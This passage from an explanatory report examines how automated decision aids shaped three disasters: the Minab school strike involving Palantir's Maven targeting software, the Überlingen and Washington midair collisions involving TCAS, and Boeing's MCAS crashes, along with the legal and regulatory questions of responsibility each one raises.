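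Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation. Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, and much of the article describes what the military would normally have done. But both accounts rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may want to protect a program or a colleague. According to Futurism, The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told the newspaper that the cause was ultimately human error, whatever the inquiry found about AI. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that the newspaper's reporting also left open whether this attack involved Maven's Claude-powered functions at all.

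The two explanations are compatible. The naval label was wrong before Maven processed it, and with a correct label the school would have come off the list. Planners might have struck it even without Maven. In 1999, long before Project Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers identified the wrong building as their target and the databases meant to catch such errors held the embassy's old address. Maven may have led people to check targets less carefully, because a site on a ranked list with no warning beside it can seem to have been verified when it has not. That would be automation bias, and it would have allowed an old clerical mistake to get through the last review.

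Albergotti's point about what AI could have noticed doesn't rule out that Maven was at fault either. Software can compare photographs or search the internet and alert a person to the result, but only if somebody has set it up to do so. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven processed the Minab record without anyone learning that it described a school.

Palantir's share of the responsibility is a separate question. A program can work as designed and still rank a false record. The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for the target database, and commanders decide what to strike. But a company that sells software for combining intelligence can reasonably be expected to show users how old that intelligence is.

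The most useful evidence would be whether the screen displayed the date of the Minab record, how long reviewers spent on it, and how often they rejected Maven's other recommendations. If reviewers examined each site carefully and rejected many, the old label would explain most of what happened. If they approved sites within seconds, that would support the account given by Bloomberg's sources.

### Who set the pace

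A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether the Tornado was a missile. In the case of the school, there were more than six years to act, from the first usable warning, an analyst's note in 2019, until just before the missiles hit.

The reviewers may nevertheless have felt rushed. They had perhaps two days to confirm about 1,000 targets for the opening attack, and their superiors had set both the date of the attack and the number of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

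Striking so many targets at once makes military sense because, once an attack begins, the enemy can move missiles, disperse ships and hide commanders. This is a good argument for hitting targets together, but it doesn't require hurried checks, since the attackers chose the day and could have done most of the checking weeks earlier. The argument is also weak for a building, which can't move. In the rule for deciding when a check is worth its delay, d is the chance that the delay lets a real threat do harm. For a fixed site that planners can check before the war starts, d is close to zero, so almost any check that might find a school is worth making.

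The remaining drawback is the labour. A ten-minute internet search for each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, which 20 people could finish in a little over eight hours. The searches would not have caught every outdated record, but they could have found the school's website.

Some later targets must have had real deadlines. A mobile missile launcher, for example, may stay in one place for only minutes. Maven uses the same interface for both kinds of target, which makes it easy to handle a building on an old list as quickly as a launcher that is about to drive away.

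### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The United States has signed the protocol without ratifying it, but its own military manual also requires feasible precautions in planning attacks.

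"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones, so the law requires less when there is really less time to decide. Planners with a fixed target and a date of their own choosing have time to search the internet, but a crew under missile attack does not. A commander who shortens the time for review makes some checks harder, but it would be odd if that also removed the legal duty to do them.

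The words "plan or decide" extend the duty to the people who draw up and review the list, as well as the officer who gives final approval. A recommendation from Maven does not relieve any of them of this duty. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The protocol also requires an attacker who doubts whether a school is in military use to presume that it is not (Article 52). This rule would have helped in Minab only if somebody had doubted the label. An information system that never prompts its users to doubt a label can therefore make the rule ineffective without anyone openly breaking it.

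### When a mistaken attack is a war crime

A state can breach the duty of precaution without any individual having committed a war crime, because the crime also depends on the attacker's state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, punishes people who intentionally direct attacks at civilian objects. Someone who sincerely believes a school is a naval building does not have that intention, even if the belief is careless. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal went further in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, holding that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians but that negligence could not.

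Negligence here would mean failing to notice a risk that a careful planner would have noticed, while recklessness would mean attacking despite knowing that the target might well be civilian. The conflicting accounts of the intelligence therefore matter legally. If the analyst's note never reached the planners, the evidence suggests negligence. If commanders saw warnings that the records were out of date and bypassed them, the case for recklessness is much stronger, though a general warning about old intelligence is weaker evidence than a specific warning about a school.

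The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission described the school as clearly identifiable. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators believed American forces had acted recklessly. EconoTimes, however, quotes the mission as naming a different crime, making a civilian object the target of an attack.

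The mission also concluded that the United States had targeted the school building intentionally, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base next door, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) on the anti-war site Antiwar.com. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that accurate guided weapons had struck the school, which makes a stray missile unlikely. But everything published about the old naval label suggests that the planners meant to hit that building and were wrong about its use.

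Under Article 51 of the protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if, among other things, it is not directed at a specific military objective. The two guided missiles hit their aim point, but an attack can still meet that definition if the attackers don't establish what the building is. Whether it does when they sincerely hold an outdated belief about the building is open to argument.

The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, thinks the failure of precaution was so plain and its result so foreseeable that the planners could hardly deny that they had at least accepted the risk. That argument is persuasive if one person had all the information, but weaker if many people each assumed that someone else had checked. The Belgrade bombing is a discouraging precedent for prosecutors. A committee that reviewed it for the Yugoslavia tribunal in 2000 advised against holding either the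 aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information.

The mission's standard of proof is also much lower than a criminal court's. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the whole report rested on interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, video, expert information and 75 documents from Iran's government (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). The investigators could not enter Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that they wrote to the US government three times and received no reply. They could establish what hit the school more easily than what anyone at Central Command had seen on a screen.

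### Whether US policy on autonomous weapons covers Maven

Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, weapons that identify possible targets, draw an operator's attention to them and rank them by priority count as semi-autonomous, provided that the operator selects the targets. Maven performs all of these functions, but the directive governs weapon systems, and Maven is planning software that can pass targets to many different weapons. The weapon used in Minab was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which flew to a destination set by people.

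Even if Maven were treated as part of a weapon system, the combination would count as semi-autonomous as long as a person selected each target, and it would normally need no special approval from senior officials. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum time for that judgment and does not specify what information they must have seen.

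Anthropic's restrictions on Claude had a similar limit. According to CSIS, the terms the Pentagon sought to remove in 2026 restricted Claude's use in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Neither restriction would obviously apply to a program that recommends a building for a human commander to approve.

This leaves decision aids under the general law of war, which applies to every attack and already requires verification. A further rule could still help, because the Pentagon examines autonomous weapons before it fields them, while compliance with the law of precautions usually comes into question after an attack has gone wrong. A similar review of Maven could test in advance whether users notice out-of-date records that testers have planted among its recommendations.

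### The unpublished inquiry and the changes since

The US military had evidence of a strike on the school's site almost immediately, an American official told the Associated Press, whose report ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports.

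In March, over 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. In July, lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. According to EconoTimes, the Pentagon had not announced a release date as of 23 October. Without the findings, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whom it holds responsible, if anyone.

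Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts want software to compare each proposed target with public services such as Google Maps and pass discrepancies to a person. This could work well for a school that appears in public listings, because they are independent of the military's records, while a second program that read the same old database would only repeat the naval label.

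People would still have to review the targets the software flagged. If it flagged one in 20, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would produce 650 cases for review, some of them difficult. Shanahan said the career field of targeting had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts.

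## Aircraft collision avoidance: Überlingen in 2002 and Washington in 2025

Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects other aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. TCAS is formally a decision aid because a pilot flies the manoeuvre, whereas MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software, moved the aircraft's tail by itself. But pilots must obey TCAS even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else, so in practice TCAS makes the decision. Aviation authorities chose this delegation openly, wrote it into their procedures and mostly regard it as a success.

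Two collisions exposed weaknesses in TCAS, the collision avoidance system used on airliners. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller's conflicting instruction, and 71 people died. In 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, too low for TCAS to issue instructions to climb or descend, and 67 people died.

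### How TCAS works

TCAS sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically, much as in the military IFF system. From the replies it works out each aircraft's distance, altitude and approximate bearing. It then estimates how long the two aircraft have before they are closest:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots (nautical miles per hour) will meet in 24 seconds. The system allows pilots five seconds to react, which leaves 19 seconds to manoeuvre. At 1,500 feet a minute, a typical rate for these manoeuvres, an aircraft climbs or descends about 475 feet in that time. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass about 950 feet apart, or somewhat less because it takes time to build up vertical speed. If both descend at the same rate, they gain no vertical separation. The TCAS units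 on the two aircraft therefore exchange messages so that they issue opposite orders.

The formula assumes that both aircraft hold their course and speed, so it can overestimate the time left when they close slowly. Aircraft 0.3 nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots have 54 seconds by this calculation, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. For warnings at low altitude, TCAS therefore also uses a fixed distance of 0.3 nautical miles, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Washington accident.

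Pilots usually get two alerts. The first, a traffic advisory, is a voice announcing "Traffic, traffic" and a highlighted symbol on a display. Crews should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre on this alert alone. The second, a resolution advisory, is an order to climb, descend or change vertical speed. TCAS never orders a turn, because it does not measure bearing accurately enough.

### What TCAS leaves out

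TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In 2006 a business jet whose transponder had stopped transmitting hit a Boeing 737 over the Amazon, killing all 154 people on the airliner, and neither crew received a warning. If a transponder replies without reporting altitude, TCAS can issue a traffic advisory but not an instruction to climb or descend.

TCAS also has no information about what a controller has told either crew to do. An aircraft may be climbing fast towards another but be cleared to level off 1,000 feet below it. This can look like a collision course from the altitudes and speeds alone, so TCAS may order an unnecessary manoeuvre. The same can happen when pilots have agreed to keep clear of each other by sight.

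### The evidence that it reduces risk

Between 1967 and 1987 the NTSB made 116 recommendations aimed at preventing midair collisions, eleven of them for a cockpit warning system. In 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, made TCAS compulsory on large airliners in 1989.

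Midair collisions are too rare for accident counts to show how much difference TCAS has made since. Researchers instead simulate large numbers of close encounters with and without it, and have estimated that it prevents most of the collisions that would otherwise occur. Counts of the orders TCAS gives pilots in real flights are less informative, because some of the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. Ground receivers recorded about 15 such orders a month near Washington's Reagan National Airport between April 2023 and March 2025.

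The benefit of TCAS depends heavily on whether pilots obey it. Suppose that TCAS would prevent 90 per cent of collisions if pilots always obeyed, and that they obey 80 per cent of the time. If ignoring an order leaves the risk unchanged, TCAS would prevent 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, of collisions. The figure would be lower if some pilots did the opposite of what TCAS ordered, because the other crew would be manoeuvring on the assumption that they would comply.

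### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. The Swiss air traffic control company Skyguide was responsible for that part of German airspace. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the sequence of events almost second by second.

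One controller in Zurich was handling all the centre's traffic because the other had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. The controller was using two workstations and two radio frequencies, and concentrating on a delayed Airbus that was approaching a nearby airport. Technicians' work on the radar system had switched off the on-screen collision warning. The display did not show that the warning was off, and the controller did not know.

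A controller in Karlsruhe had a working alarm, which went off about two minutes before the collision. The controller tried to telephone Zurich, but the direct lines were out of service and the backup had a fault. The warning therefore never reached the Zurich controller, who could still have separated the aircraft calmly.

The Tupolev crew had seen the Boeing on their TCAS display and were discussing it when both crews received a traffic advisory, 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. As that transmission ended, the two TCAS units instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev, which had just begun descending, to climb.

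The Boeing's captain followed the TCAS instruction. In the Tupolev, the copilot said that TCAS was ordering a climb, and the pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot questioned the descent again, but had no official duties on that flight. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend and told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was on their left.

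TCAS next told the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster. The system could reverse an order, but it did not do so in either aircraft. The Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" by radio 23 seconds after receiving the order to descend, once the copilot was back from the lavatory and the frequency was free. The controller missed the message because an Airbus transmission on the other frequency drowned out part of it. The controller had also turned back to the Airbus, believing that the Tupolev's descent had solved the problem. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

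### Why the pilot must obey the machine

The Tupolev crew had understandable reasons to follow the controller instead of TCAS. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the simulators they trained on had no TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* attributes part of the confusion to the regulations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, because national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. The controller was also a person who could see the whole sector on radar, while TCAS gave the crew only a symbol and a recorded voice.

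The controller's instruction might have worked by itself. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original height when it was hit, so the Boeing would probably have passed safely above it if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart, one climbing and the other descending. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, which can happen under a rule that lets each crew choose.

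The common rule favours TCAS over the controller for good reasons. TCAS updates its measurements about once a second, faster than a controller's radar, and coordinates its orders with the other aircraft. The controller in Zurich could not see those orders, so could not know that the instruction contradicted one of them. A controller has more information about the whole sector, but in the last half-minute most of it is irrelevant to whether two particular aircraft should climb or descend.

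Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots obey a TCAS order even if a controller instructed otherwise, unless obeying would be too dangerous. ICAO adopted this rule. Under its procedures, pilots must also not manoeuvre against an order, and controllers must not interfere with an aircraft whose crew has reported one. The BFU also wanted the orders to appear automatically on controllers' screens, since a busy crew may report late. A later version of the TCAS software, 7.1, improved the logic for reversing an order, which matters when the other aircraft does not comply.

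The rule limits the pilot's discretion when discretion is dangerous. It is easier to defend than Patriot's automatic mode was, because an unnecessary climb is usually harmless, unlike a missile fired at a friendly aircraft. In terms of the gas-alarm rule, F is small and d is large, so stopping to check the alarm does more harm than good.

### The Überlingen court cases

In 2004 Vitaly Kaloyev, who had lost his wife and two children on the Tupolev, killed the controller, Peter Nielsen.

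In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of eight Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted the other four. Three received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine. Those convicted included people outside the control room who had organised the night's work. This fits the BFU's conclusions, which blamed the controller for noticing the conflict too late and Skyguide's management for the single-controller shifts. Skyguide had accepted criticism of its training and safety management.

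Relatives of some of the passengers also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American companies behind the TCAS equipment, in Barcelona. Spanish courts held both companies liable, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld this in 2015. The BFU had found no sign of a malfunction in either aircraft's TCAS, but product liability can also cover an unsafe design or inadequate instructions. The investigators had given the families some support on instructions, at least, because they considered the procedures published by regulators, airlines and the manufacturer incomplete and partly contradictory.

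### Why TCAS gives no orders near the ground

Below about 1,100 feet above the ground, TCAS does not order descents. It gives no orders at all below about 900 feet during a descent or 1,100 feet during a climb, only traffic advisories. Lower still, it shows these advisories without the spoken warning.

The designers chose these limits mainly to prevent nuisance alerts. With the technology of the time, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger orders in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders indicate whether an aircraft is on the ground, so collision avoidance systems can filter out many of these alerts, but nobody adjusted the limits accordingly.

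Some caution is still justified. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near Reagan National came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. If one in ten of those encounters had produced an order, crews would have received about 39 a month, many of them while landing safely. An order during landing could have led a crew to abandon the landing and rejoin a crowded queue.

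### Washington, 29 January 2025

American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was approaching Reagan National at night with 64 people aboard. The tower asked the crew to switch to another runway, which meant circling over the Potomac at low altitude. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south along the river on a published helicopter route that crossed beneath the approach. The two aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, although the helicopter was supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, as the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) notes.

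The helicopter's instructor pilot had twice told the tower that the jet was in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet. The controller's last instruction, to pass behind the jet, came 17 seconds before the collision. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the crucial words.

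The jet's TCAS detected the helicopter and issued a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", 19 seconds before the collision. It gave no order after that because the jet was below 900 feet. PSA had trained its pilots to obey a TCAS order at once, even if the tower contradicted it, and never to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. Under that training, the crew's correct response was to look for the helicopter and continue the approach. They saw it about one second before impact.

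Pilots may not have known that the system was in this reduced mode. The display shows an amber "TA ONLY" label, but only one of five PSA pilots questioned by investigators could give the height below which orders stop. A pilot who does not know this limit may assume from the lack of an order that the traffic is not a serious threat.

Looking for the helicopter was also difficult. The spoken alert did not include the helicopter's direction, so a pilot had to check the display before searching outside, in the dark, against city lights, during a turn onto a short runway. Investigators had two PSA crews fly the approach in a simulator and told them to search for traffic for five seconds when the advisory sounded. One crew coped, but the other drifted too high and abandoned the landing, and both of its pilots rated the workload as intolerable. The sample was very small and the crews knew about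 the accident, but the result suggests that a warning that only alerts pilots to traffic can be of little use when they are too busy to look for it.

The tower had its own alarm, and the controller responded within about six seconds by asking the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. The alarm had also been audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half-hour. It sounds the same for a slight conflict as for an imminent collision, and in earlier research 81 to 87 per cent of alerts from such systems were nuisance alerts.

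### Position broadcasts and newer avoidance systems

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) could have given both crews more information. ADS-B Out transmits an aircraft's altitude, speed and satellite-derived position at least once a second. ADS-B In receives these transmissions from other aircraft and can show the crew where each one is heading. The United States has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020, with an exception for sensitive government flights, but it has not required ADS-B In.

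The helicopter was not broadcasting its position over ADS-B. Its crew had probably tried to switch ADS-B on, but the transponder was wrongly configured. The NTSB found that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. The tower could see the helicopter on radar, and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast.

The jet's lack of an ADS-B In receiver mattered more. In an NTSB simulation, an ADS-B In display in the jet would have given a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than TCAS did, and a second at 35 seconds. The first would have announced, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending." The display would not have needed the helicopter's own broadcast, because ground stations relay radar positions to aircraft with ADS-B In. At the time, though, no manufacturer had a certified ADS-B In product for that type of jet.

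The helicopter's pilots had tablets with an app that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots usually strapped the tablets to their thighs and did not look at them during low flying, and their helmets could not receive the app's audio. The jet's position was therefore available on board the helicopter but not usefully shown to the pilots.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, combines transponder replies with ADS-B and uses probabilities instead of fixed rules to judge threats. In FAA studies, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20 per cent and cut alerts by 65 per cent. Developers completed its standard in 2018, but no airline uses it yet, partly because European regulators did not accept it until 2025.

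For the NTSB, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory replayed the Washington encounter at least 100 times for each set of equipment, varying the errors in the position data. They counted how often the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Equipment | Effect in the replayed encounter |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa in the jet, existing height limits | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, still no order |
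| TCAS in the jet, orders allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision falls by more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa in the jet, orders allowed down to 300 feet | Risk falls by more than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, in the Black Hawk | Risk falls by more than 50% |

The height limit therefore mattered more in this accident than the age of the software. But the simulated pilots obeyed every order after a five-second delay, and the researchers tested only an encounter that had ended in a collision. The results don't show how many safe landings a lower limit would disrupt, so the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether it can lower the limits safely, and to require the lower limits only if it can. The NTSB recommended requiring ADS-B In and ACAS X without waiting for that study.

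### Responsibility and the law after Washington

The NTSB put the FAA first among the causes, for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and failing to act on years of warnings. It also blamed the air traffic system's dependence on pilots seeing each other, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the overloaded tower, and the Army's failure to teach pilots how far their altimeters could err. It listed the limits of the warning systems as a contributing factor. Two months before the accident, the FAA had rejected an NTSB request for wider use of ADS-B In, saying that existing requirements were adequate.

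Families of the victims sued the government, American Airlines and PSA. In December 2025 the government admitted in federal court that it had breached its duty of care and was liable, because of failings by both the controller and the Army crew. The airlines denied responsibility and asked the court to dismiss the claims against them. Their pilots had followed the procedure for a traffic advisory, so the families have to argue that the airlines should have recognised that the approach itself was dangerous.

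Congress took almost two years to agree on a response. By mid-November 2026, negotiators had settled on requiring ADS-B In but were still arguing over the military provisions (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They reached a final agreement on the ROTOR Act on 7 December. The bill sets a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The requirement covers military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, according to *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (Associated Press, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the bill.

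The bill also narrows the military's exception from ADS-B Out. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify. The Black Hawk was on a proficiency flight, which the Army had treated as sensitive because of its route and landing sites. The change would help other aircraft and controllers track military traffic, but by the NTSB's reasoning it would not have prevented this collision. ADS-B In might have prevented it by giving the jet's crew an extra 40 seconds to find the helicopter. The crew would still have had to decide what to do, because an ADS-B In display does not give instructions to climb or descend.

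## Boeing's MCAS: automatic control from one sensor

Unlike TCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moved part of the tail to push the nose down without waiting for a pilot to act or alerting the crew. On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered it on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered it on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people. MCAS worked in automatic mode, since pilots could override it. But before the first crash Boeing had left it out of their manuals, so most of the pilots supervising it did not know it existed.

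### What MCAS was for

In 2011, with Airbus selling a more fuel-efficient rival, Boeing chose to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains how this led to MCAS. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher up. That changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

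At high angles of attack, the new engines tended to push the nose up further. In a tight turn that test pilots fly for certification, the control column also went slack when it should have smoothly resisted the pilot's pull. Boeing tried fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle pilots adjust, or trim, to keep the aircraft balanced. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS became active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. It then trimmed the nose down, and moved the stabiliser back once the angle of attack had fallen.

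Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, with a limit of about 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation took

2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds

The first activations on the two accident flights lasted 10 and 9 seconds.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. This makes sense when an aircraft really is close to stalling. With a faulty sensor, however, the reading stayed high, so MCAS activated again after each correction. If a crew reversed only four-fifths of each 2.5-degree movement, half a degree would remain each time. After five activations the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees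 out of position, the same as after one uncorrected activation.

### What MCAS did not use

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used the reading from only one at a time, even though the other was available.

Time pressure cannot explain this omission, because a computer can compare two numbers in a tiny fraction of a second. Such a short delay would have been harmless, so by the gas-alarm rule almost any chance of a false reading justified the comparison.

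In 2015 a Boeing engineer questioned the reliance on a single sensor, and in 2016 other employees raised concerns about the effect of false readings and pilots' ability to cope with repeated activations. The House committee found that their colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly and in some cases dismissed them. No rule required Boeing to report the concerns to the FAA, and it did not do so. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

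### What Boeing did not show the pilots

On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. Boeing had told it that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope".

Cost was one motive. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact", and decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an older function that also moves the stabiliser.

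Boeing's lawyers told the committee that Boeing staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. Even if that is true, the disclosures may not have helped much. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA knew about MCAS, but that unconnected groups had each received only fragments of the information, so few people could see what the whole system did.

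Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, gave Congress a different reason for leaving MCAS out of the manual. He said the company did not want to add more information than pilots would find useful. Horvitz and Barry's formula for choosing what to display supports the general principle, since pilots who would respond to any unwanted trim the same way don't need to know its cause. But a description of MCAS would have given them another option. MCAS did not operate with the flaps extended, so a crew that knew this could have extended the flaps and left them out.

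The pilots also lacked an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended every MAX to have this alert, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, and most had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and left the correction for a later software update. The alert would have directed pilots and mechanics to the faulty part, though it would not have explained why the nose was going down.

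Boeing had considered adding a separate cockpit light to show when MCAS failed to operate, but dropped the idea. The light probably would not have come on during either accident flight, because MCAS was operating as designed on a false reading. Pilots would at least have known from the light that the system existed.

### Lion Air flight 610

The fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight. A repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor, which read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and it kept shaking until landing. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds.

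The crew countered several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he reconnected the motor, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The aircraft's log did not mention the shaking column or the cutout switches, so the next crew took over without knowing how the previous crew had kept the aircraft in the air. Indonesia's final report counted this omission among nine contributing factors, which *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises.

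On flight 610 the column began to shake again, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, suggesting that the crew did not know which instruments to believe. MCAS activated after they retracted the flaps, and again about five seconds after they had countered it.

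The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating, but nothing in the cockpit showed a link between the flaps and the trim. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation but did not fully cancel the last few, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive warning 737 MAX operators that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. The FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Neither the directive nor Boeing's bulletin of the previous day mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked for more information.

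By March 2019, pilots therefore had more information than the Lion Air crews had. Shortly after flight 302 took off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The captain's column shook, his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and a general caution light came on. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds.

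The captain began to reverse this about three seconds after the movement stopped, but only did so partly. Five seconds after he finished, MCAS activated again. He fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of balance from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the FAA had instructed.

This stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the electric trim that the pilots needed to restore the balance. They had to keep pulling back on their columns or trim with a hand-turned wheel, which becomes very heavy to turn when an aircraft is flying fast and badly out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric switches, so somebody had probably reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft pitched down.

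### The four-second assumption

Before the FAA certifies a new aircraft, the manufacturer estimates how serious each possible failure would be, which determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning it might make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. If Boeing had rated it "catastrophic", MCAS could not have relied on one sensor, because FAA rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

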